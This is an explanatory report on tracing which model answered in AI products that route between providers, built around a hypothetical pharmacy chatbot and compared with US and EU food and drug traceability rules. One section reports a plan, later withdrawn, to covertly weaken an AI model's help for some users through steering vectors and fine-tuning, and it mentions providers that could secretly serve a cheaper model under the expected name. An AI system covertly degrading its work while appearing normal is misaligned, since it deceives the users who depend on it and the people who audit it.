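# Tracing which model produced an output in AI products that route between providers

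## How a routed AI product answers a request

A routed AI product is an application that sends each request to one of several AI models, which may belong to different companies. The user sees one brand and one chat window whichever model answers. The models are large language models, programs that use billions of learned numbers, called weights, to write text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Product makers route requests because models differ in price, speed and skill, and because a product that relies on one supplier stops working when that supplier has an outage.

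Routing causes little trouble until an answer does harm and somebody has to find out which model wrote it, whether that model was at fault, and who else received answers from it. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) describes how such an inquiry tends to start. A customer complains, and an engineer opens the log and finds the question, the answer, a token count and perhaps a model name. The engineer often cannot tell which route the request took, or whether the model behind the name was still the one the team had tested.

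### A pharmacy chatbot with three models

As a hypothetical example, a pharmacy chain's app has a chatbot called the medicines assistant, which gives 10,000 answers a day about drugs, doses and side effects. It uses three models.

| Model | Answers a day | Who runs it | Name the pharmacy's software asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000 | one provider | a fixed version |
| B | 3,000 | one provider | an alias |
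| C (open-weight) | 1,000 | two hosts, 500 answers each | the model's public name |

A provider is a company that runs a model and answers requests to it. A version is one fixed, dated release of a model. An alias is a name that points to whichever version is current, so the weights behind it can change from one day to the next. Model C is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights, so any company with suitable computers can provide it. Two companies provide it here, and the pharmacy uses both.

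### From the customer's screen to the server and back

A customer asks a pharmacy's AI product whether she can take ibuprofen with lisinopril, her blood-pressure tablet. A careful answer would include a warning, since ibuprofen can make the tablet less effective and strain the kidneys. Her screen shows the pharmacy's logo but not which model will reply.

Her question goes first to the pharmacy's own application, which adds material she never sees: standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier messages in the chat, and perhaps a passage from a drug leaflet. The pharmacy's developers have approved three models but do not yet know which one will get this question.

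The application sends the package to a gateway, a service that passes requests to many providers through one connection. Cloudflare's *AI Gateway’s next evolution* describes one such product, with one interface to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, a single bill, and automatic fallbacks. A fallback is a second model or provider that answers when the first is down, is overloaded or refuses. A gateway can make it unclear which provider answered, as well as which model. Vercel's gateway sends a request for Claude Sonnet 4 to whichever provider is available, so requests for the same model can run on different companies' machines.

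The router is the software inside the gateway that chooses a model or provider for each request. If it picks model B, this is the first point at which a record can link the customer's question to a model. The gateway's operator holds that record, which contains only the model's alias because that is what the router requested.

Model B's provider turns the alias into a version. Schmalbach reports that, according to Google's documentation, its "latest" names switch to each new release, with notice beforehand, and that Google advises most production applications to name a stable version instead. The provider may also run safety checks at this stage and reroute the request based on the results. It then assigns the request to one of many servers, which generates the answer. Only the provider's engineers can see which group of servers handled the request, on which chips and with which software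 build.

The answer returns through the same layers with some data attached, typically a model name, a request identifier and a token count. Any layer can drop that data. The application needs only the text for the chat window, and only the text reaches the customer. She therefore knows the least about the model, even though she may take tablets based on its answer. The provider can look up the exact model version, but it sees a request from a gateway's account and never learns what the customer did next.

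Fallbacks change this path. Schmalbach notes that on the gateway OpenRouter, a fallback can start when a provider is down, has reached its rate limit, or declines to reply on content-moderation grounds. The response then includes the name of the model finally used. One provider's filter might refuse a question about overdoses and another's might accept it, so in a pharmacy product, sensitive questions may follow a different path from routine ones.

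### How a router decides

The simplest routers follow fixed rules. The pharmacy could send every question in Spanish to model B and everything else to model A. Schmalbach describes OpenRouter's default as a rule of this type that favours the cheapest provider, takes recent outages into account and keeps the remaining providers as fallbacks. An investigator can re-run a fixed rule months later if somebody recorded the prices and outages at the time of the request.

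A trained classifier replaces the rule with a prediction. It is usually a small model that has learned from past examples which questions a cheap model handles well. RouteLLM, a research system that Schmalbach covers, learned from preference data (records of which of two answers people preferred). Amazon's commercial Bedrock service similarly predicts how well each model in a chosen family would answer, weighs quality against cost, and returns the name of the model it used. To replay such a decision, an investigator needs the exact version of the classifier that made it, because retraining changes which questions go to which model without any change in the pharmacy's own code.

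Other routers use a language model as a judge, giving it the question and descriptions of the candidates to choose from. This handles unusual questions that nobody wrote a rule for, but it adds a model call and some delay. The judge may also choose differently when given the same question twice, because language models normally pick their tokens partly at random.

A cascade tries a cheap model first and escalates to a stronger one when the draft looks weak. Schmalbach cites FrugalGPT, a study in which cascades matched a strong model's performance at much lower cost in some settings. If a cheap answer costs 1 unit, a strong answer costs 10, and the router escalates a share *p* of questions, the average cost is 1 + 10*p* plus the cost of checking the draft. Leaving out the check, that is 4 units at *p* = 0.3, compared with 10 for using the strong model every time, and the cascade costs more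 once *p* exceeds 0.9. Cascades complicate tracing because two models may have answered the same question while the customer saw only one of the answers. If the customer saw a bad answer from the cheap model, the check that should have caught it also failed.

Cloudflare's Auto Router went into public beta in October 2026. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that the router uses a classifier to score each request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and context dependence, then picks a model based on those scores. On Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router failed ten more tasks in every hundred than Claude Opus 5.5, a strong Anthropic model, at a third of the cost. A company might accept that trade-off for sorting emails, but a general benchmark can't show whether the gap would be wider or narrower on drug questions.

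InfoQ also reports that practitioners have questioned how the stakes score persists through a long session. For example, a pharmacy customer might mention in her first message that she is pregnant, then ask in her ninth whether two tablets would be all right. The ninth message looks trivial if it is read without the first.

In LLMRouterBench, a 2026 benchmark that Schmalbach summarises, many routing methods performed similarly under a common test, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline. An investigator therefore can't assume that a hard question went to the strong model because it was hard.

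### What "the same model" can mean

Suppose two customers ask the ibuprofen question and get different answers, but both records list the same model. Chance alone could explain the difference, because models pick tokens with some randomness. But the systems that produced the answers may also have differed in some way that the model name doesn't show.

A family name, such as Claude or Gemini, is the least specific kind of name, covering models of several sizes and generations. One underlying model can also have more than one name. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced a single model under two names, distinguished by the safeguards around it.

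A model family can have several versions, and an alias doesn't identify which one produced an answer. If model B's provider releases a new version under the same alias overnight, the pharmacy's 3,000 daily answers come from new weights in the morning, while its code and logs look the same as before.

Two copies of one version can still differ in numerical precision. A provider may store each weight in 16 bits, or round it to 8 or 4 bits to save memory and money. Both model C's hosts could truthfully advertise model C while one runs a rounded copy. Rounding shifts the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token, though usually not enough to change which token it picks. But suppose the full-precision copy gives "avoid" a probability of 0.41 and "take" 0.40. A shift of 0.02 is enough to reverse their order, and because each later token depends on the earlier ones, the rest of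 the output can change too.

The next layer is serving software, the programs and chips that turn weights into text. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Anthropic runs Claude on three hardware platforms. One of the bugs was in a compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for a particular chip. Such a bug can spoil answers on one platform while the same weights work properly on another.

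The instructions and settings that the product adds come last. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes in unusual detail how much these can matter. In March the company lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium. This setting governs how long a model works on a problem before answering. Later that month the company introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions. In April it added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more, and one evaluation then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

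Users complained that Claude had got worse, but developers who called the same models directly were unaffected. Each change had reached different traffic at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline, and Anthropic's own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. Someone outside the company who knew only the model's name would have attributed the decline to the model.

### When the provider changes the route

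The pharmacy or its gateway does the routing described so far, but providers also route requests inside their own systems. Two episodes at Anthropic show how little of this internal routing a customer may see.

In the first case, Anthropic accidentally sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, from 5 August to 4 September 2025. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice posted for customers during the investigation, reported that this affected a small percentage of requests. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gave the figures as 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request sent to the wrong servers.

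A low failure rate per request can affect many people because each person sends many requests. Someone who sends 40 requests, each with an independent 1% chance of going wrong, has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one bad answer (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). The real chances were not independent because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages tended to go to the server that had taken the first, so bad answers would have come in runs. Exposure also depended on where a customer bought access. The misrouted share of requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed under 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

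Anthropic attributed the whole episode to bugs and denied ever lowering quality to cope with demand. (Resellers who deliberately serve a cheaper model than the one they name are a separate problem.) Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, quotes Anthropic's Jason Clinton as saying in 2024, in response to similar complaints, that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran exactly the same software. That may well have been true at the time. In August 2025, a customer's log would have correctly listed "Sonnet 4" whether or not the bugs had affected a request.

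In the second episode, the switch between models was deliberate. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic said in the launch post that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that the classifiers would also flag harmless requests.

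According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5's programming interface (the API) blocks a flagged request by default and returns a reason. Developers who want the fallback have to switch it on. The same question can therefore get an answer from Opus in Anthropic's own app and a refusal in another developer's app.

With the fallback on, the response names the model that actually answered. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn developers that statistics built on the *requested* model will be wrong whenever a fallback occurs. Their guide for developers contains some traps for a tracer:

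- If the block comes before any text has appeared, a streamed answer (one that arrives piece by piece) simply begins with Opus's words, and no event in the stream marks the switch.
- Once a conversation has fallen back, later turns can go straight to Opus with no marker in their content. The usage record at the end of the response is the reliable place to look.
- If the block comes midway, Opus carries on from Fable's unfinished text, and the one answer has two authors.

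The routing has continued to change since then. An October 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists Opus 5 as the usual fallback for biology, chemistry and life sciences, and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The classifiers review everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the customer never typed can trigger a switch. The topics the page names include toxicology and drug design. A medicines assistant built on Fable 5 would deal with closely related subjects, and a leaflet passage added by the application might be enough to trigger a switch.

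At launch, Anthropic handled requests about building frontier language models, such as the infrastructure for training them, differently from other requests. Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would covertly weaken its help. The original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), lists the methods as prompt modification, steering vectors (numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour one way) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (a small set of extra trained weights). Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the newsletter author thezvi, quotes the rest of that estimate, which placed the traffic in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

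Researchers and developers objected within hours. Their main complaint, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, was that a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't. Anthropic backed down almost immediately. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, it explained that it had chosen a hidden safeguard because it could be narrower and ship sooner. Users can probe a visible one, so it has to be robust, and that takes time. The company called this the wrong trade-off and apologised. Under the system card as revised by 11 June, flagged requests of this kind fell back to an Opus model, as other flagged requests did. On 12 June, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on a US government order.

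An answer is harder to trace when the safeguard is hidden. The visible fallback changes the model and reports the change, but the hidden safeguard altered the system and left the name "Fable 5" in place, so even a complete log of model names would have shown nothing unusual. The critics Goldman quotes knew about the practice because Anthropic had disclosed it in a paragraph of the 319-page system card.

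### Traceback and trace-forward

Traceback means following records from a harmful item to its source, and it needs one good record of one answer. If the assistant had told the customer with the lisinopril that the two drugs were safe together, traceback would lead from that answer to the application, the gateway, model B, and the version that the alias pointed to at that minute.

Trace-forward means following records from a faulty source to everything it supplied. If the fault lies in a version of model B that went live eight days before the complaint, about 24,000 other answers came from it, and the pharmacy will want to find the customers who received them. To do that, it needs a record of every answer, searchable by source. If the records show only the product's name, the pharmacy has 80,000 answers to review. If the fault were instead in one host's copy of model C, only 4,000 answers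 would be affected, but if the log recorded only the model and not the host, the pharmacy would also have to review 4,000 answers from a host that was not at fault.

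## How food and drug law traces a product

Food and drug regulators have long relied on traceback and trace-forward when a product makes someone ill. European food law, US food law and US drug law differ in how much a company must record about the goods it handles.

### One step back, one step forward

Since January 2005, Article 18 of Regulation 178/2002, the European Union's general food law, has required every food business to be able to identify who supplied it with a food or ingredient and which businesses it supplied. It must give the authorities that information on demand. A shop doesn't have to identify the consumers who buy from it.

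Suppose a bag of mixed salad from a shop in Lyon makes someone ill. The inspector asks the shop, which names a wholesaler. The wholesaler names the factory that washed and bagged the leaves, and the factory names its growers. This system is cheap, and no company has to reveal its suppliers to anyone but the authorities. But the inspector has to contact the businesses one at a time, and one with poor records can end the search.

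Article 18 also doesn't require the factory to record which deliveries went into which bags. If the factory bought lettuce from three growers that week, all three remain under suspicion. The European Commission's guidance recommends such records but doesn't make them compulsory, and later EU rules require a lot reference for food of animal origin and for sprouts. If an AI product met only the Article 18 standard, the pharmacy could name its gateway and the gateway could name its providers, but perhaps nobody could say which provider answered a given question.

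### A bag of salad under US food law

The United States already had a one-step rule of this type under the Bioterrorism Act of 2002. In the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, Congress directed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to require extra records for higher-risk foods. The FDA published the resulting Food Traceability Rule in November 2022. It applies to listed foods, including fresh leafy greens, and to products that contain a listed food in the same form.

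The FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* requires businesses to make records at certain points in a food's supply chain, called critical tracking events. Each record must contain certain facts, called key data elements, such as the product, quantity, place and date. Once a business has assigned a lot code, which is an identifier shared by all goods made or packed together, the record must also include that code.

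According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, the record-keepers for a typical item of produce are the farm, harvester, cooler, initial packer, distributor and retailer. For bagged salad, a factory also keeps records. In this invented example, R1 is a lot of romaine lettuce and M1 is a lot of mixed salad.

| Event | Who makes the record | Lot code |
|---|---|---|
| Harvesting and cooling | Farm or harvester, then cooler | None yet |
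| Initial packing | Packing house | Packer assigns R1 |
| Shipping and receiving | Packing house and salad factory | R1 |
| Transformation (washing, mixing, bagging) | Salad factory | Factory assigns M1 and records R1 as an input |
| Shipping and receiving | Factory and distribution centre | M1 |
| Shipping and receiving | Distribution centre and shop | M1 |
| Sale to the customer | Nobody | No record required |

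A distribution centre may not replace M1 with its own code. Food gets a new code only at initial packing, at the first landing of fish, at transformation, or when it arrives from an exempt business without one.

Records must also identify the lot code source, the place where a business assigned the code. Katherine Vierk, who leads the FDA's work on the rule, said at a public meeting that the code and its source let investigators go more quickly to the points where contamination might have occurred (FDA, *Challenges and Solutions in Lot Level Food Traceability*, 2026). An inspector who finds M1 in the shop's records can call the salad factory straight away. Under a one-step rule, if there were three distributors between the factory and the shop, the inspector would have to make three more requests.

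A business has 24 hours to give the FDA its records, unless the agency agrees to a longer period. During an outbreak or recall, most businesses must also supply the relevant data as a sortable electronic spreadsheet. Otherwise, paper records are acceptable. Each business keeps a traceability plan that names a person who can answer questions and describes how the business stores records and assigns codes. A farm's plan also includes a map with the coordinates of each field.

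### When a factory mixes lots

On Monday morning the salad factory runs romaine from lots R1 and R2 and spinach from lot S1 through the same wash line and bags the mix as lot M1. In the afternoon it makes lot M2 from the rest of R2 and a new spinach lot, S2. Mixing counts as a transformation under the rule, so the factory has to record which lots went into each new lot.

If a customer falls ill after eating from an M1 bag, the suspects are R1, R2 and S1. If a second customer falls ill after eating from M2, the suspects for that bag are R2 and S2. Assuming a single contaminated lot caused both illnesses, it must be one that appears in both lists:

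{R1, R2, S1} ∩ {R2, S2} = {R2}

Investigators can then trace forward from R2 to M1, M2 and anything other factories made from the same lettuce. Without the mixing record, they would know only that both bags came from one factory. R2 may also not be the source. If the wash water was dirty, the common source is the factory, and everything it made that day is suspect, including bags with no R2 in them. Similarly, when two models give bad answers through one application, the fault could lie in the instructions the application added to both requests.

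Mixing also enlarges a recall. Half a tonne of contaminated lettuce would fill 2,500 bags of 200 grams. Mixed evenly through a five-tonne batch of salad, it makes 25,000 bags suspect, and nobody can tell from the records which are safe.

### A box of tablets

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act, which Congress passed in 2013, requires companies to trace individual packages of prescription drugs. A manufacturer of lisinopril, the blood-pressure tablet in the pharmacy example, prints a product code, a serial number, a lot number and an expiry date on each box, both as text and in a square barcode. No other box of that product has the same serial number.

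When the manufacturer sells the box to a wholesaler, it sends an electronic record listing the product, serial number, date, and the names and addresses of buyer and seller. It also sends a statement that it is authorised to sell the drug and has not knowingly shipped an illegitimate one. The wholesaler sends its own record when it sells the box to a pharmacy, and each company keeps its records for six years. Dispensing to a patient isn't a transaction under the Act, so the tracing records stop at the pharmacy.

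Until November 2023, each seller also had to pass on a history of earlier sales. The Act ended that duty when electronic tracing of individual packages was due to begin. An investigator now builds the history by asking the companies for their records.

If one box contains the wrong tablets, its serial number can be used to trace the sales of that box. If the manufacturer discovers that it made a whole night's production too strong, it can use the lot number to trace every box from that night. In an AI product, a request identifier works like the serial number, and the model version and host together work like the lot number. The pharmacy needs the request identifier for traceback, and the version and host for trace-forward.

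The Act's records begin after the factory has blended a tablet's ingredients. Separate manufacturing rules require the factory to record which batch of each ingredient went into each lot. A company that later repackages the drug must put its own identifiers on the new packs and keep a link to the originals. An investigator can therefore trace a serial number to a lot, then use the factory's batch record to trace the lot to its ingredients.

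The drug law also gives companies a way to check an identifier. A pharmacist who suspects a box is counterfeit can send its serial number to the manufacturer, which has 24 hours to say whether the number is one of its own. This catches invented numbers, but a number copied from a genuine box would pass unless somebody noticed the same number in two places.

### How well tracing has worked in tests

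For *Traceability in the Food Supply Chain* (2009), the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, bought 40 food products and tried to trace each one through every stage back to the farm or the border. According to Supermarket News, the products were four each of ten types of food. The office told Congress in March 2009 that it had traced five of the 40 all the way back.

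According to Produce Processing (2009), three of the five successes were cartons of eggs that had gone directly from farm to retailer. The other two were a bottle of water and a container of yogurt, which investigators followed through four facilities and four farms. For 31 products, they could identify only facilities that had "likely" handled the item, because companies had no specific lot codes or couldn't show exactly when raw materials arrived or finished goods left. They couldn't trace the remaining four (a tomato, a bag of ice, a bottle of fruit juice and another bottle of water) because at least one company in the chain had no information. CIDRAP News' *US inspectors find food products hard to trace* (2009) adds that some facilities did not know they had to keep contact details for their sources.

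Forty products are too few to give a national success rate. In most of the failures, though, the investigators found a set of likely facilities but lacked the detail to connect a particular item with a particular delivery. A lot code is meant to provide that detail.

The result also shows how small gaps in records add up along a chain. If each of five hand-overs has a 90% chance of leaving a usable record, and failures are independent, the whole chain can be traced 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). At 66% per hand-over, it can be traced one time in eight, the same proportion as the inspector general's five in 40.

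Walmart's head of food safety, Frank Yiannas, tested how quickly the company could trace a product by giving his staff a package of sliced mangoes from one of its shops and asking which farm the fruit came from. They took 6 days, 18 hours and 26 minutes. Walmart then ran a trial with IBM in which businesses along the mango supply chain entered their data into a blockchain, a shared database that each participant can keep a copy of and whose past entries are hard to alter. With the blockchain, the same search took 2.2 seconds. Yiannas later became a deputy commissioner at the FDA and worked on the Food Traceability Rule.

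Walmart's two times cover different amounts of work. The week included finding the records and contacting the companies that held them, whereas the 2.2 seconds covered a search of records that suppliers had already collected and entered. Any well-organised shared database might have been as fast. A blockchain protects an entry from later changes, but it doesn't prevent someone from entering the wrong farm.

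The FDA ran a broader exercise between 9 March and 1 April 2026, with 15 volunteer companies in six supply-chain scenarios. It asked each company for a spreadsheet of records about a specific product over a short range of dates, to be ready within 24 hours. Most met the deadline, according to the FDA (2026). The contents were less complete, as Food Safety Magazine's *FDA Traceability Rule Readiness Exercises Reveal Supply Chain Coordination Matters* (2026) reports:

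| What the FDA looked for | Share of participants' records |
|---|---|
| Lot code present, at least inconsistently | 80% |
| Properly assigned lot code at every event | 40% |
| Some information on the lot code source | 73% |
| Complete lot code source at every event | 27% |

With 15 companies, 40% would be six and 27% would be four. These firms volunteered and knew it was an exercise, so the average firm would probably do worse. A quick reply is also weak evidence that a product can be traced, because the spreadsheet may lack the one field that connects it to the next company's records.

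The inspector general also studied drug tracing at 40 pharmacies and other dispensers. FDAnews (2018) reported that 26 had received all the tracing information the law required. Of the other 14, two did not know about the requirements. Twenty-five of the 40 said that checking the tracing information was not part of their procedure for receiving drugs, so a wrong record could have reached most of the dispensers without anyone looking at it.

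Two years later, the HHS Office of Inspector General published *Ownership—But Not Physical Movement—of Selected Drugs Can Be Traced* (2020). Investigators tried to trace 44 selected drug products from dispenser back to manufacturer. They could trace ownership completely for 37 and partly for the other seven, according to FDAnews' *OIG Says FDA Needs More Supply Chain Authority*. Physical movement was much harder to trace. For 21 of the 44, they could not identify where the owners, or the logistics firms working for them, had shipped the drugs from.

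A wholesaler can own a box that sits in another company's warehouse, and the Act requires a record of the sale but not of where the box is stored. If a warehouse's refrigeration failed and the drugs spoiled, sales records might not show which boxes had been there. The inspector general recommended that the FDA ask Congress for the power to require records of a drug's complete physical path.

Becker's Hospital Review reports that investigators used Medicare claims from early 2018 and chose drugs at high risk because of their cost, demand, or history of theft and counterfeiting. The 21 in 44 figure is therefore not an estimate for all drugs. The claims also date from before package-level electronic tracing, so the study can't show how well the present system works.

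### Why companies have struggled to comply

Much of the difficulty with the food rule is in distribution centres, the warehouses that supply shops. The FDA's *Identifying Additional Flexibilities for Satisfying the Food Traceability Rule's Lot-Level Tracking Requirement*, a discussion paper from 2026, describes what companies have told the agency. A pallet can arrive with several lots on it, and the lots mix further when workers move the cases into a pick slot, from which they fill orders. Some operators say they would have to scan every case to know which lots went to which shop, and they worry about the cost.

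Many centres therefore infer the codes. Their software records when each lot arrived, which slot it went to and the order in which workers should pick, such as earliest expiry date first. It uses these records to work out which lots a shop probably received. Companies have told the FDA that this method is fairly accurate but will always produce some errors, and that they fear breaking the rule if they rely on it.

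Some companies have proposed recording a "reasonable range" of lot codes for each shipment. As a variation, the FDA suggests that the centre could name the lots it believes it shipped, such as 5, 6 and 7, and add that lots 4 and 8 may have been included. The agency has asked how wide the range should be allowed to be, for instance whether two or three codes could replace one.

Ranges make it harder to compare cases. Suppose two shops have sold contaminated salad. If the first shop's records list lots M1 to M3 and the second shop's list M3 to M5, M3 is the only lot in common. If both list M1 to M5, comparing them rules out no lots. A recall of M3 would have to include every shop with M3 in its range, even those that never received it. A log that names model C but not its host likewise leaves two possible sources.

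Single items are also hard to trace. A warehouse may open a case of twelve bags to send a shop three, and the lot code is often only on the case. Returned goods can have the same problem. A supermarket kitchen that makes sushi needs a transformation record for trays it sends to a nearby branch, but not for sushi it sells at its own counter.

Companies also depend on one another for data. According to the discussion paper, even the few firms nearly ready for the original deadline were worried about it, because their suppliers and customers were not ready. At industry roundtables held by the Reagan-Udall Foundation (2025), a non-profit that supports the FDA's work, participants mentioned low awareness of the rule, complicated labels and the limits of warehouse software. In the 2026 exercises, agreement between trading partners on what to record and share mattered more than any particular technology.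 Some large buyers had made agreement harder by setting their own data formats, so suppliers had to build a separate solution for each format. Companies would like a common standard, but the 2011 Act does not let the FDA prescribe specific technologies for keeping the records.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

The original deadline for complying with the Food Traceability Rule was 20 January 2026. In August 2025 the FDA proposed a 30-month delay, and Congress then used a spending act to order the agency not to enforce the rule before 20 July 2028. In Section 780 of that act, Congress told the agency to look for more flexible ways to meet the lot-tracking requirement.

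Nearly 40 people were on the programme for the FDA's meeting on that subject on 15 June 2026. Participants broadly supported the rule's safety aims, and much of the discussion was about mixed lots, broken cases and complex distribution networks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The FDA said it had not yet decided which flexibilities to offer. It scheduled a second public meeting for 6 November, where it also planned to take comments on exempting certain restaurants and other small food businesses with annual revenue between $250,000 and $1 million, according to Beach (2026), in *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule*. The deadline for written comments is 6 December, according to Marler (2026), in *The food Traceability Rule has been law since 2022*.

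Bill Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, opposes loosening the lot-code requirement. In *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11* (Marler, 2026), he argues that the lot code is the only part of the rule that shortens a traceback, and that without it companies would be left with only paperwork. His example is a summer 2026 outbreak of the parasite Cyclospora, which he says sickened more than 20,000 people and which investigators linked to lettuce at Taco Bell restaurants. The traceback took weeks, and Marler, whose firm represents many of the victims, attributes much of that time to records that probably lacked a matching lot code. The Safe Food Coalition cited the same outbreak when it asked Congress to end the delay of the rule, according to *Coalition wants Congress to rescind delay of food traceability rule* (Beach, 2026).

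The current funding law expires on 11 December, and Marler expects the next one to determine whether Section 780 continues. Whether more flexibility would do the damage he predicts depends largely on how often warehouses infer the wrong lot. The FDA's discussion paper repeats the industry's view that inference is "fairly accurate" but gives no error rate.

Drug tracing is further along. Larger pharmacies lost their temporary exemption from the package-level requirements of the Drug Supply Chain Security Act in November 2025, but small ones are exempt until 27 November 2027, fourteen years after Congress passed the Act. The FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* defines a small pharmacy as one whose owner employs 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and qualified technicians. The agency is using the extra time to finish an assessment of small pharmacies, publish it for comment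 and hold a public meeting.

### Five tests for an AI product

The laws, and the ways tracing has failed under them, suggest five tests for the records of an AI product that routes between models.

1. **A unique identifier.** Each answer needs its own number, and each source needs a code that always means the same thing. Model B's alias and the bare name "model C" both fail this test, since neither identifies one fixed source.

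2. **A record at every hand-over.** The application, the gateway and the provider should each record the request and pass on its identifier, as a distribution centre must pass on a lot code. The 2020 drug study is a warning to record the physical path too. A gateway's bill shows which company it paid for an answer, but that company may have rented the computers from somebody else.

3. **Links across mixing.** One answer can combine a system prompt, a passage from a leaflet, a draft from a cheap model and an ending from a fallback. Its record should point to all of them, as the salad factory's record for M1 points to R1, R2 and S1.

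4. **Fast retrieval.** An investigator should be able to search the records quickly in both directions. Even the FDA's 24 hours is a long time for a chatbot. While the pharmacy waited for a provider's records, the medicines assistant would give another 10,000 answers.

5. **A way to check that the record is true.** A food inspector can compare the code on a case with the code in the file, and a laboratory can test the tablets in a suspect box. The text on a customer's screen has no label, and a provider that secretly served a cheaper model could simply write the expected name in its log.

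## What to record each time a request changes hands

The pharmacy, the gateway's operator and the provider each know only part of how the medicines assistant produced an answer. An investigator can combine these parts later only if all three companies recorded theirs with the same identifier.

### The route receipt

In May 2026 Schmalbach proposed a common format for this information, which he calls a route receipt. Each receipt is a short record of the model, version, provider and fallbacks that served one answer. It is sent with the answer, so the pharmacy would have its own copy and would not need to ask the provider for one months later.

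Each receipt has ten compulsory fields. Four are administrative: the format version, a receipt identifier, a request identifier and the time. Five describe what happened: the kind of model name the software asked for (fixed, moving alias, router or unknown), whether a fallback took over, whether a safety system stepped in, the class of region that handled the request, and whether the answer was complete. The tenth lists anything the provider has withheld. The provider fills in all ten even when nothing unusual happened, because an entry such as "no fallback" lets an engineer rule out that possibility.

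The optional fields include the requested model (the name the software asked for), the resolved model (the one that actually ran), the service tier, the reasoning effort, the tools used and the chain of providers. Schmalbach illustrates them with an invented legal-technology company, Northstar, whose AI product overlooks an exception in a contract. The receipt lists the requested model as "contract-pro-latest" and the resolved model as "contract-pro-2026-04-18". It also shows that there was no fallback, no drop in service tier and no shortened input. Northstar's engineers had tested the version from 2 March, so they can compare the two on the same contract.

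Both model fields are optional, so a receipt could satisfy the format without identifying the model that answered. The pharmacy would have to require both fields in its contracts. It would also need the provider chain, because two hosts run model C.

The format also has no standard field for the chips or software that ran the model, and Schmalbach deliberately leaves out details of a provider's infrastructure. During Anthropic's misrouting bug in 2025, a correctly routed request and a misrouted one could therefore have had identical receipts. A provider could close this gap with a serving code, an arbitrary label such as "k-8841" that changes whenever the chips, software or numerical precision change. The code would protect trade secrets because it would show that something had changed without revealing the details.

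Providers have good reasons to hide some other details. An attacker could use the exact threshold of a safety filter to get round it, and a competitor could copy a router's scoring rules. Schmalbach keeps these out of the receipt altogether. For other sensitive fields, the provider must mark what it has hidden and give a reason, such as privacy, a trade secret or that nobody collected the data. How much a reader sees depends on who they are:

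- Customers see a few plain labels, such as "search used" or "fallback occurred".
- Developers see request identifiers, the resolved model or its general class, and broad reasons for a fallback.
- Administrators see totals, such as how often fallbacks happen.
- Auditors see the fullest version, including the reason for each redaction.

Anthropic's app labels a fallback response with the name of the model that answered, according to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The pharmacy could show the customer a short number identifying each answer. If she quoted it in a complaint, staff could find the record without searching by time and wording.

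### What eight platforms recorded in April 2026

Schmalbach compared his format with the public documentation of eight platforms as of 29 April 2026. Six are commercial services, and the other two, vLLM and SGLang, are open-source programs that companies use to run models on their own machines.

| Platform | What a customer or operator could see | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Service tier, web searches, citations, data-location settings | A separate record of what an alias resolved to, and a broad fallback record |
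| Anthropic API | Service tier, web searches, citations, usage counts | A general record of the resolved version and the full fallback path |
| Amazon Bedrock | Service tier, and the model its prompt router chose | A trace of tool searches, and the region for each request |
| Google Vertex AI / Gemini | Stable and "latest" model names, thinking budget, routing settings | A record of the route that served an answer |
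| Microsoft Foundry | Notices about model lifecycles, and router modes | A route record for each answer |
| OpenRouter | Provider routing, fallback settings, the fallback model used | A trace of tool searches, and a single combined record |
| vLLM | Server settings and logs, for the operator | A portable record for each answer |
| SGLang | Server settings and performance figures, for the operator | A portable record for each answer |

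None of the eight offered a single portable record of the whole route. Schmalbach surveyed documentation, not live behaviour, so a gap means only that he found no such field in the pages he consulted.

He seems to have underrated OpenRouter. In April 2026, OpenRouter's *Get request & usage metadata for a generation* already described a service that lets a developer use an answer's identifier to look up the provider's name, the list of attempts including fallbacks, and the provider's own identifier for the answer. By November, OpenRouter had added the data region, the service tier and, for an answer replayed from a cache, the identifier of the original. The record has no field for numerical precision, so the pharmacy could use it to find out which host ran model C but not whether that host had rounded the weights.

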